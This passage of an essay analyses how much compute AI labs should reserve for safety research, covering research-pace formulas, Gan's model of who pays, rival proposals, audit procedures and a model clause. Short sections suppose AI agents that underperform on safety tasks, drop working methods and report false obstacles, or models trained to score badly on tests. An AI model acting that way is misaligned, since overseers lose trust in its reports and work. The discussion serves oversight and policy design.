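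Budgets also give some evidence about the exponent. Under this formula, if the exponent were 0.45, a team that could freely trade salaries for chips, and did it well, would spend 45% of its money on compute. But safety teams can rarely make that trade, because managers usually decide on staff and chips separately.

The formula may also be too generous to compute. Greenblatt considers an alternative in which a shortage of one input does more to limit the value of the other, though he thinks it less likely. One version, with both inputs set to 1 at today's level, is

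pace = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute).

Four times the compute would then raise the pace by only 51%, and even unlimited compute would raise it by 82%. A safety team short of people could be in this position.

### How much compute explains Anthropic's acceleration

The best recent evidence on what drives AI research is about capabilities. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other labs' models included. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training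 compute didn't explain it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that this leaves out the compute for experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive. They have ten times as many ideas to test, so their lab has a strong incentive to give them more research compute, up to ten times as much. If they get the full ten times, the pace in Greenblatt's formula also rises tenfold, with 55% of the effect (measured in logarithms) due to AI and 45% due to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

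The calculation assumes that the lab can get each extra chip for the same cost as the last. In practice it has to buy scarce chips or take them from customers and training runs. If the cost of one more chip doubled whenever research compute doubled, a lab with tenfold labour would do best to raise its research compute by a factor of only about 2.3. AI's part of METR's 80% would then be 62%.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much research compute may have contributed. According to the figures Gan cites, the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year before. If spending had already been growing at a similar rate, this growth wouldn't by itself explain an acceleration. Research compute would then have grown unusually fast only if Anthropic had moved chips to research from other uses, which it may have done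 to some extent. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If the share for everything else rose from 62% to 73%, research got about 18% more compute than it otherwise would have, which makes the pace only 8% faster under Greenblatt's formula.

This is weak evidence, because the percentages are limits rather than measurements, and they wouldn't show a shift from training runs to experiments. Anthropic's own records of research compute could resolve this, but how much safety research gains from compute would still be unknown, since Tadepalli takes Greenblatt's exponents as given and METR studied capabilities.

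### When AI agents do the research

AI agents may be making compute the tighter limit on research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons backwards from METR's estimate. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so for models to improve twice as fast, researchers would have to find algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter about equally in finding them, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labour today is about tenfold.

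In Greenblatt's formula, with ten times the labour and the same compute, each extra chip adds 3.5 times as much progress as before, but doubling the compute still increases progress by 37%. In the alternative formula, the gain from doubling the compute rises from 29% to 80%, because researchers now have too few chips to test all their ideas. If AI speeds up safety researchers as much as it does their colleagues, a safety compute allotment that was adequate in 2025 could be too small by late 2026.

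Agents also run on compute, so a safety team has to divide its chips between running agents and running the experiments they propose. But the team can then use compute to replace some of the staff it can't hire, which was the idea behind OpenAI's Superalignment team. Substituting compute for staff would make the return on compute higher than it would be with an exponent of 0.45.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a split between experts who expect AI research to accelerate itself and those who think a shortage of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, will hold it back. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A company that can move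 chips to its most productive researchers may also avoid a compute shortage that its safety team can't avoid.

### When agents do safety work badly

Extra compute for agents adds less to safety research if the agents do that work badly. Suppose an agent completes 16% of a set of coding tasks framed as capabilities research, but only 10% of the same tasks framed as safety research. A safety team would then need 1.6 times as many attempts as a capabilities team to complete the same number of tasks.

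The loss would be larger if the failures were hard to spot. If an agent dropped a method that works and reported an obstacle, researchers might conclude that the method doesn't work. To avoid such mistakes, they would have to check more of the agents' work by hand, which would use up the staff time that the extra compute was supposed to save.

Before a lab counts on agents to turn compute into safety research, it can look for such a gap by giving each new model matched tasks under both framings. The test should cover several kinds of safety work, because an agent could do well on interpretability and badly on experiments that train a model to misbehave.

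### Gan's model of who pays

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one lab during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The lab puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety therefore starts with about 9% of research compute, more than the roughly 6% that Anthropic estimated for itself. Total compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months with these shares.

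The pace of capabilities research is

pace = φ × √(x × K),

where x is the share of compute in capabilities research, K is the lab's total compute, and φ is how productive the research is. Gan lets φ rise tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The square root means that halving the research share cuts the pace to 71% of what it was, not to half. It would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months. Without growth in compute the delay would be 7.5 months, but a lab that reaches each stage later has more chips when it gets there.

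Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, at a rate of

learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%),

where s is safety's share of all compute and 1 is the starting rate. Half of the learning would happen without any compute set aside for it, since a lab also learns by studying the models it has already released. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only 21%.

The risk in the model is that humans permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up each month that a dangerous AI system is in use, and the rest comes with each step to a more capable system. Knowledge reduces both parts of all later risk by the same proportion, so gaining it earlier does more good.

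Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capabilities research. If it comes from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. Taking it from capabilities research delays every later model, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each stage but also keeps the lab at each dangerous stage for longer. On balance, the extra time helps. In Gan's main comparison, moving a unit of compute from capabilities research to safety removes 25% more risk than moving one from customers.

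Slowing capabilities research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need once the period ends. The harm depends on how many of those chips could serve customers. Gan calculates that if customers could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once the period ends, they lose less by giving up compute for the extra safety research. Below that threshold, finishing late does them little harm, and they lose less if capabilities research slows.

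Gan then limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the service they would get during the takeoff period. If all the safety compute comes from customer service, this limit allows a constant safety share of 14.8%, which cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Varying the share over time cuts it to 51%, with the lab starting with more than a third of its compute in safety and lowering the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting high helps because early safety knowledge protects against most of the danger still to come, and because customers lose less from an early cut, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. Letting the lab slow capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

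### The risks are assumptions

The fall from 75% to 51% follows from numbers Gan put into the model and is not a forecast. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, a figure from the same example. If the pause is assumed to cut the risk to 30% or 50% instead, the final risk changes from 51% to 43% or 58%, respectively.

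If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%, and if it is 5%, the policy lowers it to 2.6%. The policy removes about half of the accumulated danger in each case because the model assumes safety knowledge is equally effective whatever the starting risk. Readers who think the starting risk is much lower than 75% can therefore still use the comparison between customers and research. Doubt that safety research works so well is a stronger reason to set the risk figures aside.

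The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because an AI that is still under control helps align the next ones. In one test where the danger continued afterwards, a policy with the same 11.5% limit left the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

### Raising safety's share from 5% to 10%

A smaller change shows how the two sources differ. Suppose the lab raises safety's share of its total compute from 5% to 10% and keeps it there. The table applies Gan's equations and starting assumptions to this case.

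| | Customers pay | Capabilities research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, safety and customers | 50%, 10%, 40% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| Pace of capabilities research | Unchanged | 5% slower |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 18.6 |
| Customers' compute during the period | 11% less | Unchanged |
| Value of service that customers lose | 5.7% | 6–11% |
| Modelled risk, starting from 75% | 65% | 63% |

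If the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research, that research loses a tenth of its compute. The square root of 0.9 is 0.95, so the pace falls by about 5% and the period ends 18 days late. Replacing the square root with Greenblatt's exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 gives slowdowns of 3% and 7%.

If the extra safety compute comes from customers' share, they lose 5 of their 45 percentage points, or 11% of their compute. The lost service is worth only 5.7% of the total, because Gan assumes that the lab gives up the least valuable uses first. Total compute grows by about 12% a month, so customers' compute would always be about a month behind what it would otherwise have been.

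If the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research, customers lose about 6% if the chips freed at the end can't serve them and 11% if they all can. For two further points of risk reduction, that loss is very low in the first case and high in the second. Either way, the losses from doubling the safety share look small next to the fall in risk, but the fall depends more than the losses do on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works.

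### What could change who should pay

Gan's answer changes under assumptions that are no less reasonable than the baseline. One such assumption is how strongly the pace of capabilities research responds to compute, which the baseline represents with an exponent of 0.5. If the exponent is below 0.31, taking compute from capabilities research delays it so little that the extra safety compute should come from there, however many chips customers could use. Greenblatt's low guess of 0.3 falls just within that range. If the exponent is above 0.85, the compute should come from customers' share even if they could never use the freed chips.

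Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. It should come from capabilities research if that has more than 64% of the compute, since losing one percentage point then slows it less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capabilities work. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research itself, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

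How much customers value more compute is harder to estimate. Gan models this with a square root as well. If extra compute is worth less to customers who already have a lot, each further cut hurts them more, and the case for slowing research instead gets stronger. Estimates of how demand for AI tokens responds to price suggest this is the case, though they cover only the short run. Together with Anthropic's accounts, they make taking compute from customers look like the wrong default for a lab like Anthropic, at least when its customers already want more compute than it can supply.

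The model leaves out two things that could matter more than any of these numbers. First, it has no prices, and the lab's total compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab earns. A real lab that served its customers less would have less money for chips, so over time both safety and capabilities research would have less compute. Second, rivals in the model don't respond to what the lab does. Competition enters only as a 12-month limit on delays, which assumes that a competitor would need about a year to catch up. An 18-day delay would matter more to a lab whose lead is a few weeks than it does in the model.

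### If safety research also speeds up capabilities

In Gan's baseline, safety research doesn't make models more capable. Mixed-purpose work does, since a coding model that no longer cheats on its tests is also a better programmer. Suppose a unit of safety compute advances capabilities half as much as a unit of capabilities compute. Doubling safety's share by taking compute from customers would then speed up capabilities research by about 2.4%. Taking the compute from capabilities research would slow it by 2.4%, half of the 5% in the table. If safety compute advanced capabilities as much as capabilities compute does, taking compute from capabilities research wouldn't slow capabilities progress.

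Customers do benefit from this, because they get better models sooner. A regulator who knew about the effect could use that gain to pay for more safety compute. But a policy meant to give safety researchers more time could leave them with less time.

Gan tested how much this uncertainty adds to risk by choosing a fixed division of compute before knowing how safety research works. Thirteen versions of the model differed in how productive safety research was, whether its results still held for stronger models, and whether it sped up capabilities, among other things. In the ten versions where it didn't speed up capabilities, risk under the fixed division was within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest achieved by any constant division Gan compared. In the other three, the gap was as large as 5.9 points, which occurred when customers could use all the freed chips. Knowing in advance whether safety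 research speeds up capabilities would have removed that gap, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it.

When a safety method changes how a lab trains a model, the lab can measure part of this effect by training two copies, with and without the method, and comparing them on ordinary coding and science tests. Ideas that spread from safety teams to the rest of the lab are harder to trace, and their effects may not show up until a later model.

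## How to write and check a rule that reserves compute for safety

In 2023 OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but set no schedule and no penalty. By the end of 2025, the promised amount was about 1% of the company's compute. A better rule has to specify whether it reserves a share or a fixed amount, what total a share is measured against, and when the rule starts. It also has to specify who spends the compute, who gives it up, and what happens if someone breaks the rule. None of the main proposals specifies all of this.

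### The main proposals

The best-known demand comes from Bengio, Hinton and 23 other prominent researchers. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024, they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They pointed to estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. They argued that training bigger models wouldn't solve problems such as false but convincing answers, and thought preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

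In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen later proposed a cap on capabilities research with no minimum for safety, so a company could choose how to divide the rest between customers and safety. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra time to set up something more durable.

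Both plans aim mainly to slow AI progress. In a LessWrong forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) makes a more modest demand that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as models improve further. ptd calls this "obviously, not enough", but thinks that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

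The economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. At the usual American estimate of $10 million for the value of a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones simulated how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI if that risk could be anything up to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. This supports spending a lot on safety, but it doesn't show that the money should go to compute in particular.

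### A share or a fixed amount

Reserving a share of compute for safety, rather than a fixed amount, makes the reserved compute grow with the company. But a fixed amount is easier to check, because the auditor doesn't need to know the company's total. A company also can't meet it just by shrinking the rest of its research. A rule can combine the two by requiring a share and forbidding the reserved amount to fall from one year to the next.

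Reserving a large share of compute for safety might be wasteful. A 25% share of Anthropic's compute in July 2026 would have been almost 300,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 71,000. At $2 an hour each, the extra chips would cost about $4 billion a year. By the rough formula for research speed, four times the compute would make safety research less than twice as fast. A team that had to use its whole allotment would probably run some experiments just to use it up.

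The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a minimum of about 5%, seeing what the compute produces, and then raising the minimum. Requiring companies to make the compute available, rather than use it all, would also help, because researchers elsewhere could then use whatever the company's own teams didn't need.

### What the share is a share of

Bengio and colleagues' one-third rule applies to money, so it doesn't reserve any particular amount of compute. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on AI research, including $8 billion on compute. A third for safety would be $3.3 billion. If the safety teams spent half of that on salaries and the rest on compute, they would get about $1.7 billion of compute, or 21% of the company's research compute. An advantage of a budget rule is that it lets a company hire people instead of buying chips nobody needs.

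Their third also covers a lot of work, including reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. They describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but that would be true only if about another third went to neither safety nor capabilities. If all the rest went to capabilities, safety would get half as much.

ptd's "25% compute for safety" doesn't name a base, and the difference is large. The table applies the proposals to the example lab from Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure, which uses 4% of all its compute for safety research and 64% for capabilities research. For the proposals by Bengio and colleagues and by ptd, it assumes that total research stays at 68% of compute, so the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research.

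| Proposal | Starts | Safety research, at least | Capabilities research, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, a third of research, applied to compute | At once | 23% | 45% |
| AI Futures Project, 25% of all compute | Pilots at once, in full once AI can automate coding | 25% | 5% |
| Dean and Larsen, 15% cap | January 2027 | No minimum | 15% |
| ptd, 25% of research compute | At 205 on the ECI | 17% | 51% |
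| ptd, 25% of all compute | At 205 on the ECI | 25% | 43% |

Under the cap, the example lab could leave safety at 4% and give customers all the compute it took from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's own example gives safety 11% and customers 51%, but their rule wouldn't require that split. A cap slows capabilities research, but it has to be combined with a minimum to guarantee compute for safety.

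### When the rule should start

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. ptd chose a score of 205 by comparing disasters. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, caused about $700 billion in damage. ptd's candidate for the most damaging AI attack so far is a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3–6 billion. The best public model at the time scored 169. Five points on the index used to correspond to a doubling of the length of task that models can complete, and ptd treats this as a doubling of danger. Going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint for the hack, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, and adding 36 to 169 gives 205.

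ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The result hardly depends on the cost of the hack, since $3 billion gives 208 and $6 billion gives 203. It depends much more on how fast danger grows. If danger doubled every three points, the same method would give 191. The 25% comes from nuclear plants too, where ptd puts safety at 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. But that is a share of the cost of building a plant with known safety methods, and AI companies would be paying for research into methods that don't exist yet.

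In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, 31 points below the trigger of 205. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate models would reach the trigger in 2.2 years, around the start of 2029. Progress may now be faster, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that 174 was above the earlier trend. ptd cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, so the table gives dates for both 205 and 210.

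| Points gained per year | Models reach 205 | Models reach 210 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | January 2029 | June 2029 | 4 months |
| 20 | May 2028 | August 2028 | 3 months |
| 28 | December 2027 | February 2028 | 2 months |

Two to four months is very little time to learn anything from the extra compute, let alone use the findings in training the next model. Early safety compute also removed more risk than late compute in Gan's model. Starting at 205 would therefore be too late even if 25% were the right share.

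A trigger is still a good idea. Bengio and colleagues want requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, because legislators can't keep up with sudden advances. The trigger has to cover unreleased models, or a company could delay the rule by keeping its best model for its own staff. It should use one fixed version of the index, since a revision could change every score. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by retraining a model on the tested skills and looking through the company's research records. Setting a date for the minimum to rise would also help, in case the measurement fails.

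### Who spends the compute

Most proposals leave the compute with the company's own safety teams, who have access to its models and know how it trains them. But then the company also decides what counts as safety, and a minimum share gives it a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety. Westover and Sheffield would guard against this with a strict definition, and the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and code.

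A company won't want to use its best training code in an experiment if it has to publish the code afterwards, so its safety researchers might end up studying methods that the company no longer uses. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, companies could get approval in advance to withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that they published any advance in capabilities. If this works, auditors would have fewer hard cases to decide, but the pilot would have to show whether the research stays useful.

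Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. In July 2026, 1% of Anthropic's research compute was about 12,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 500 times the size of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Outsiders have less reason to relabel their work as safety research, but few of them could use that much compute soon, and many would also need access to the company's models. To keep the recipients independent of the company, someone else should choose them.

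A tax could pay for a similar pool. A 1% tax on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would raise about $400 million a year, enough to rent 15,000 H100s around the clock at $3 an hour. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends using such revenue to fund AI oversight, but warns that a careless tax can encourage avoidance or fall on the wrong people. A tax on every chip, for example, would also fall on universities.

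Taxing compute wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race each other and divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. A higher price increases safety only if safety responds more to spending on safety than to spending on performance. Otherwise the tax makes AI less safe, at least before anyone spends the revenue. The government could exempt safety research from the tax, but then companies would again have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

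The economist Brian Albrecht objects to compute taxes in general because they discourage useful work. The blog post *compute tax* (2026) defends such a tax for an emergency in public finances, but accepts that the lost work would be significant. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a surcharge on the tokens that customers buy. That might suit their aim of protecting government revenue, but it would leave a company's own training runs untaxed.

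### Who gives it up

Gan found that whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute depends on the lab, so a rule can leave this choice to the company. The AI Futures Project instead sets a 70% minimum for customers, which protects the company's income and makes capabilities research give up nearly everything.

A company or country that follows a rule taking compute from capabilities research may fall behind one that doesn't. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped entirely, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so China might get the results of racing ahead anyway. A government that doubts these estimates has good reason to be wary of a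 5% limit on capabilities research.

The objection is much weaker against a modest minimum for safety. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share at the expense of capabilities research caused a delay of only 18 days. A law that applied the same rule to every large company would also keep any of them from losing its lead to a rival that ignored the rule.

Tight caps are also dangerous if they end suddenly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about another of the AI Futures Project's plans, a US–China deal that would pause software progress while both countries built up compute. If the deal collapsed, all that compute could speed up AI development. On a smaller scale, the example lab could more than quadruple its capabilities compute the day a 15% cap ended. Ending a safety minimum of 10% or 25% would allow a far smaller increase.

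Some researchers would rather restrict which models a company uses for its own research. Under a "deployment lag", for instance, staff could use only models at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a lag to slow it more in the long run. A lag doesn't reserve any compute for safety, though, so the rule would also need to set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

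### What happens on a breach

OpenAI faced criticism over its 20% pledge but no other penalty. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures in documents where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated law. Executives and directors who could be liable for a false figure would probably have their own staff check it before publication.

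But penalties for false reports don't help if a company admits that it missed its target. A fine for missing the target would have to be large, because a company that held back 10,000 H100-equivalents for three months would save about $66 million at $3 an hour each, and might simply accept a $1 million fine. Making the company make up the missing hours, with extra, is simpler and gives the compute back to the researchers who lost it. The company has to do this soon, because compute provided next year would come too late to test a model before its release this month.

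### Bills and company commitments

No law or prominent bill seems to reserve compute for safety research. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a US Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A disclosure law could cover compute, and a developer could cite its safety compute as a reasonable step, but a company could probably comply with either law without reserving any particular share of its compute for safety.

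The tax proposals have other purposes. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Another bill described in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* would put stock from large AI companies into a public wealth fund.

Companies have promised little more. Anthropic hasn't tied its measured 6% to a minimum, although its plan to bring in outside evaluators would make a minimum easier to check. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. They wanted a way to enforce a limit, which would also help enforce a reserved share.

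### How to check a company's figures

A company's own report isn't enough to show that it follows the rule. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the US and China all require some self-reporting from AI developers, but that this doesn't replace outside oversight. Dean and Larsen describe a procedure for checking how a company divides its compute, which an auditor could also use to check a safety minimum.

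1. **Log every job.** The company records each job's owner, chips and running time, and the code and data for research jobs. The log also identifies any AI agent that started the job.
2. **Convert the chips to one unit.** The company converts the hours to H100-hours at published rates.
3. **Classify the jobs.** AI models and staff sort the research into capabilities and other work, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
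4. **Publish the totals.** Dean and Larsen suggest doing this every two weeks. The report would include the method, the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company didn't count as capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute.
5. **Audit the report.** An independent auditor checks the totals against the logs and examines a random sample of jobs.

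A small invented log shows how much the second and third steps matter.

| Research job | Chip-hours | H100s per chip | H100-hours | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 96,000 on GB200s | 2.5 | 240,000 | Capabilities |
| Training a model not to cheat on tests | 40,000 on H100s | 1 | 40,000 | Mixed-purpose |
| Training autoencoders | 20,000 on H100s | 1 | 20,000 | Safety |

Safety gets 12.8% of the chip-hours but only 6.7% of the H100-hours, because the capabilities team has the faster chips. Counting the mixed-purpose job as safety would raise safety's share of H100-hours to 20%.

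Sampling projects in proportion to their compute makes a large mislabelled project more likely to be picked than a small one. If a tenth of the supposed safety compute were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%, but the cumulative chance would grow with every report. The reviewer still has to recognise that the project is mislabelled, which is harder when the work serves both safety and capabilities.

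The auditor also has to check that the log is complete. Lifland separates this from checking the jobs the auditor can see, because a company could follow the rule on the chips running those jobs and break it on others. The auditor can compare the log with records of chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. According to the United Nations brief, one company makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a government could also trace where those chips went. In a company filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so an auditor there would need to inspect the whole pool rather than just a separate safety cluster.

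Electrical measurements might eventually help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a GPU and trained a model to recognise permitted work (running a finished AI model or sitting idle). The system caught all 188 attempts to hide training among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs monitored separately would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large data centre would need a much lower rate or a way to combine the signals. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and it can't distinguish safety training from capabilities training. It could therefore help check that a minimum share of compute goes to serving customers, but it would do little to check a minimum for safety.

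The tools for verifying and evaluating AI are immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement aren't ready to use. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A national rule is easier to check than an international agreement because the government can require access and punish lies. The AI Futures Project expects auditors working inside the companies to be enough.

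Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure would work if companies tried hard to get around it. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Without anyone lying, employees who want a good figure could still resolve every doubtful case in the company's favour, or the company could move work to an outside supplier. Dean and Larsen would have companies state explicitly that they aren't doing such things, and whistleblower protection would also help. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

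That accuracy would be adequate for a cap on capabilities research but not for a small minimum for safety. If the 6% is a share of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which would weaken a cap without making it useless. A company that reported 6% for safety might be using almost none, so a small minimum needs a closer check of the jobs that count toward it. That check is feasible because those jobs make up a small part of the log. The 6% is also an estimate for a system that no company has tried, and Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

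### A model clause

A clause for a contract or a law could fix most of these faults. The clause below initially reserves 10% of research compute, within the 5–20% range that the AI Futures Project suggests for pilots. That would have given Anthropic's safety researchers about two thirds more compute in July 2026. The share rises to 25% when models reach 190 points, instead of 205. If models gain 14 points a year, they would reach 190 around the end of 2027, about 17 months before reaching 210. These percentages are provisional because nobody has measured how much compute safety research needs. Mixed-purpose work counts if the company publishes it, which avoids both banning useful work and arguing at length over labels.

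1. "Research compute" means all compute that the Company uses to develop, test or study AI models, in H100-equivalent hours at published conversion rates. It excludes serving customers, safeguard classifiers and routine monitoring.
2. In each quarter, the Company shall make at least 10% of its research compute available for safety research, and no fewer hours than in the same quarter of the previous year.
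3. The minimum share shall rise to 25% on January 1, 2028, or in the first quarter after any of the Company's models, released or not, scores 190 on the November 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whichever comes first.
4. Safety research that also makes models more capable counts toward the minimum only if the Company publishes the results and code within six months, except for details that the auditor allows it to withhold.
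5. The Company's head of safety research shall decide how to use the reserved compute, which shall include the newest chips in the same proportion as the rest of the Company's research compute.
6. The Company shall offer any unused hours in the following quarter to outside safety researchers chosen by an independent panel, with the access to models that their projects require.
7. The Company shall publish its research compute and safety compute every quarter. An independent auditor shall check both against the Company's logs, chip inventory and power records, examine at least 30 safety projects picked at random in proportion to their compute, and publish the estimated error.
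8. If the Company misses the minimum, it shall provide one and a half times the missing hours in the following quarter, on top of that quarter's minimum. Until it has done so, it shall not begin a training run larger than any it has already completed.
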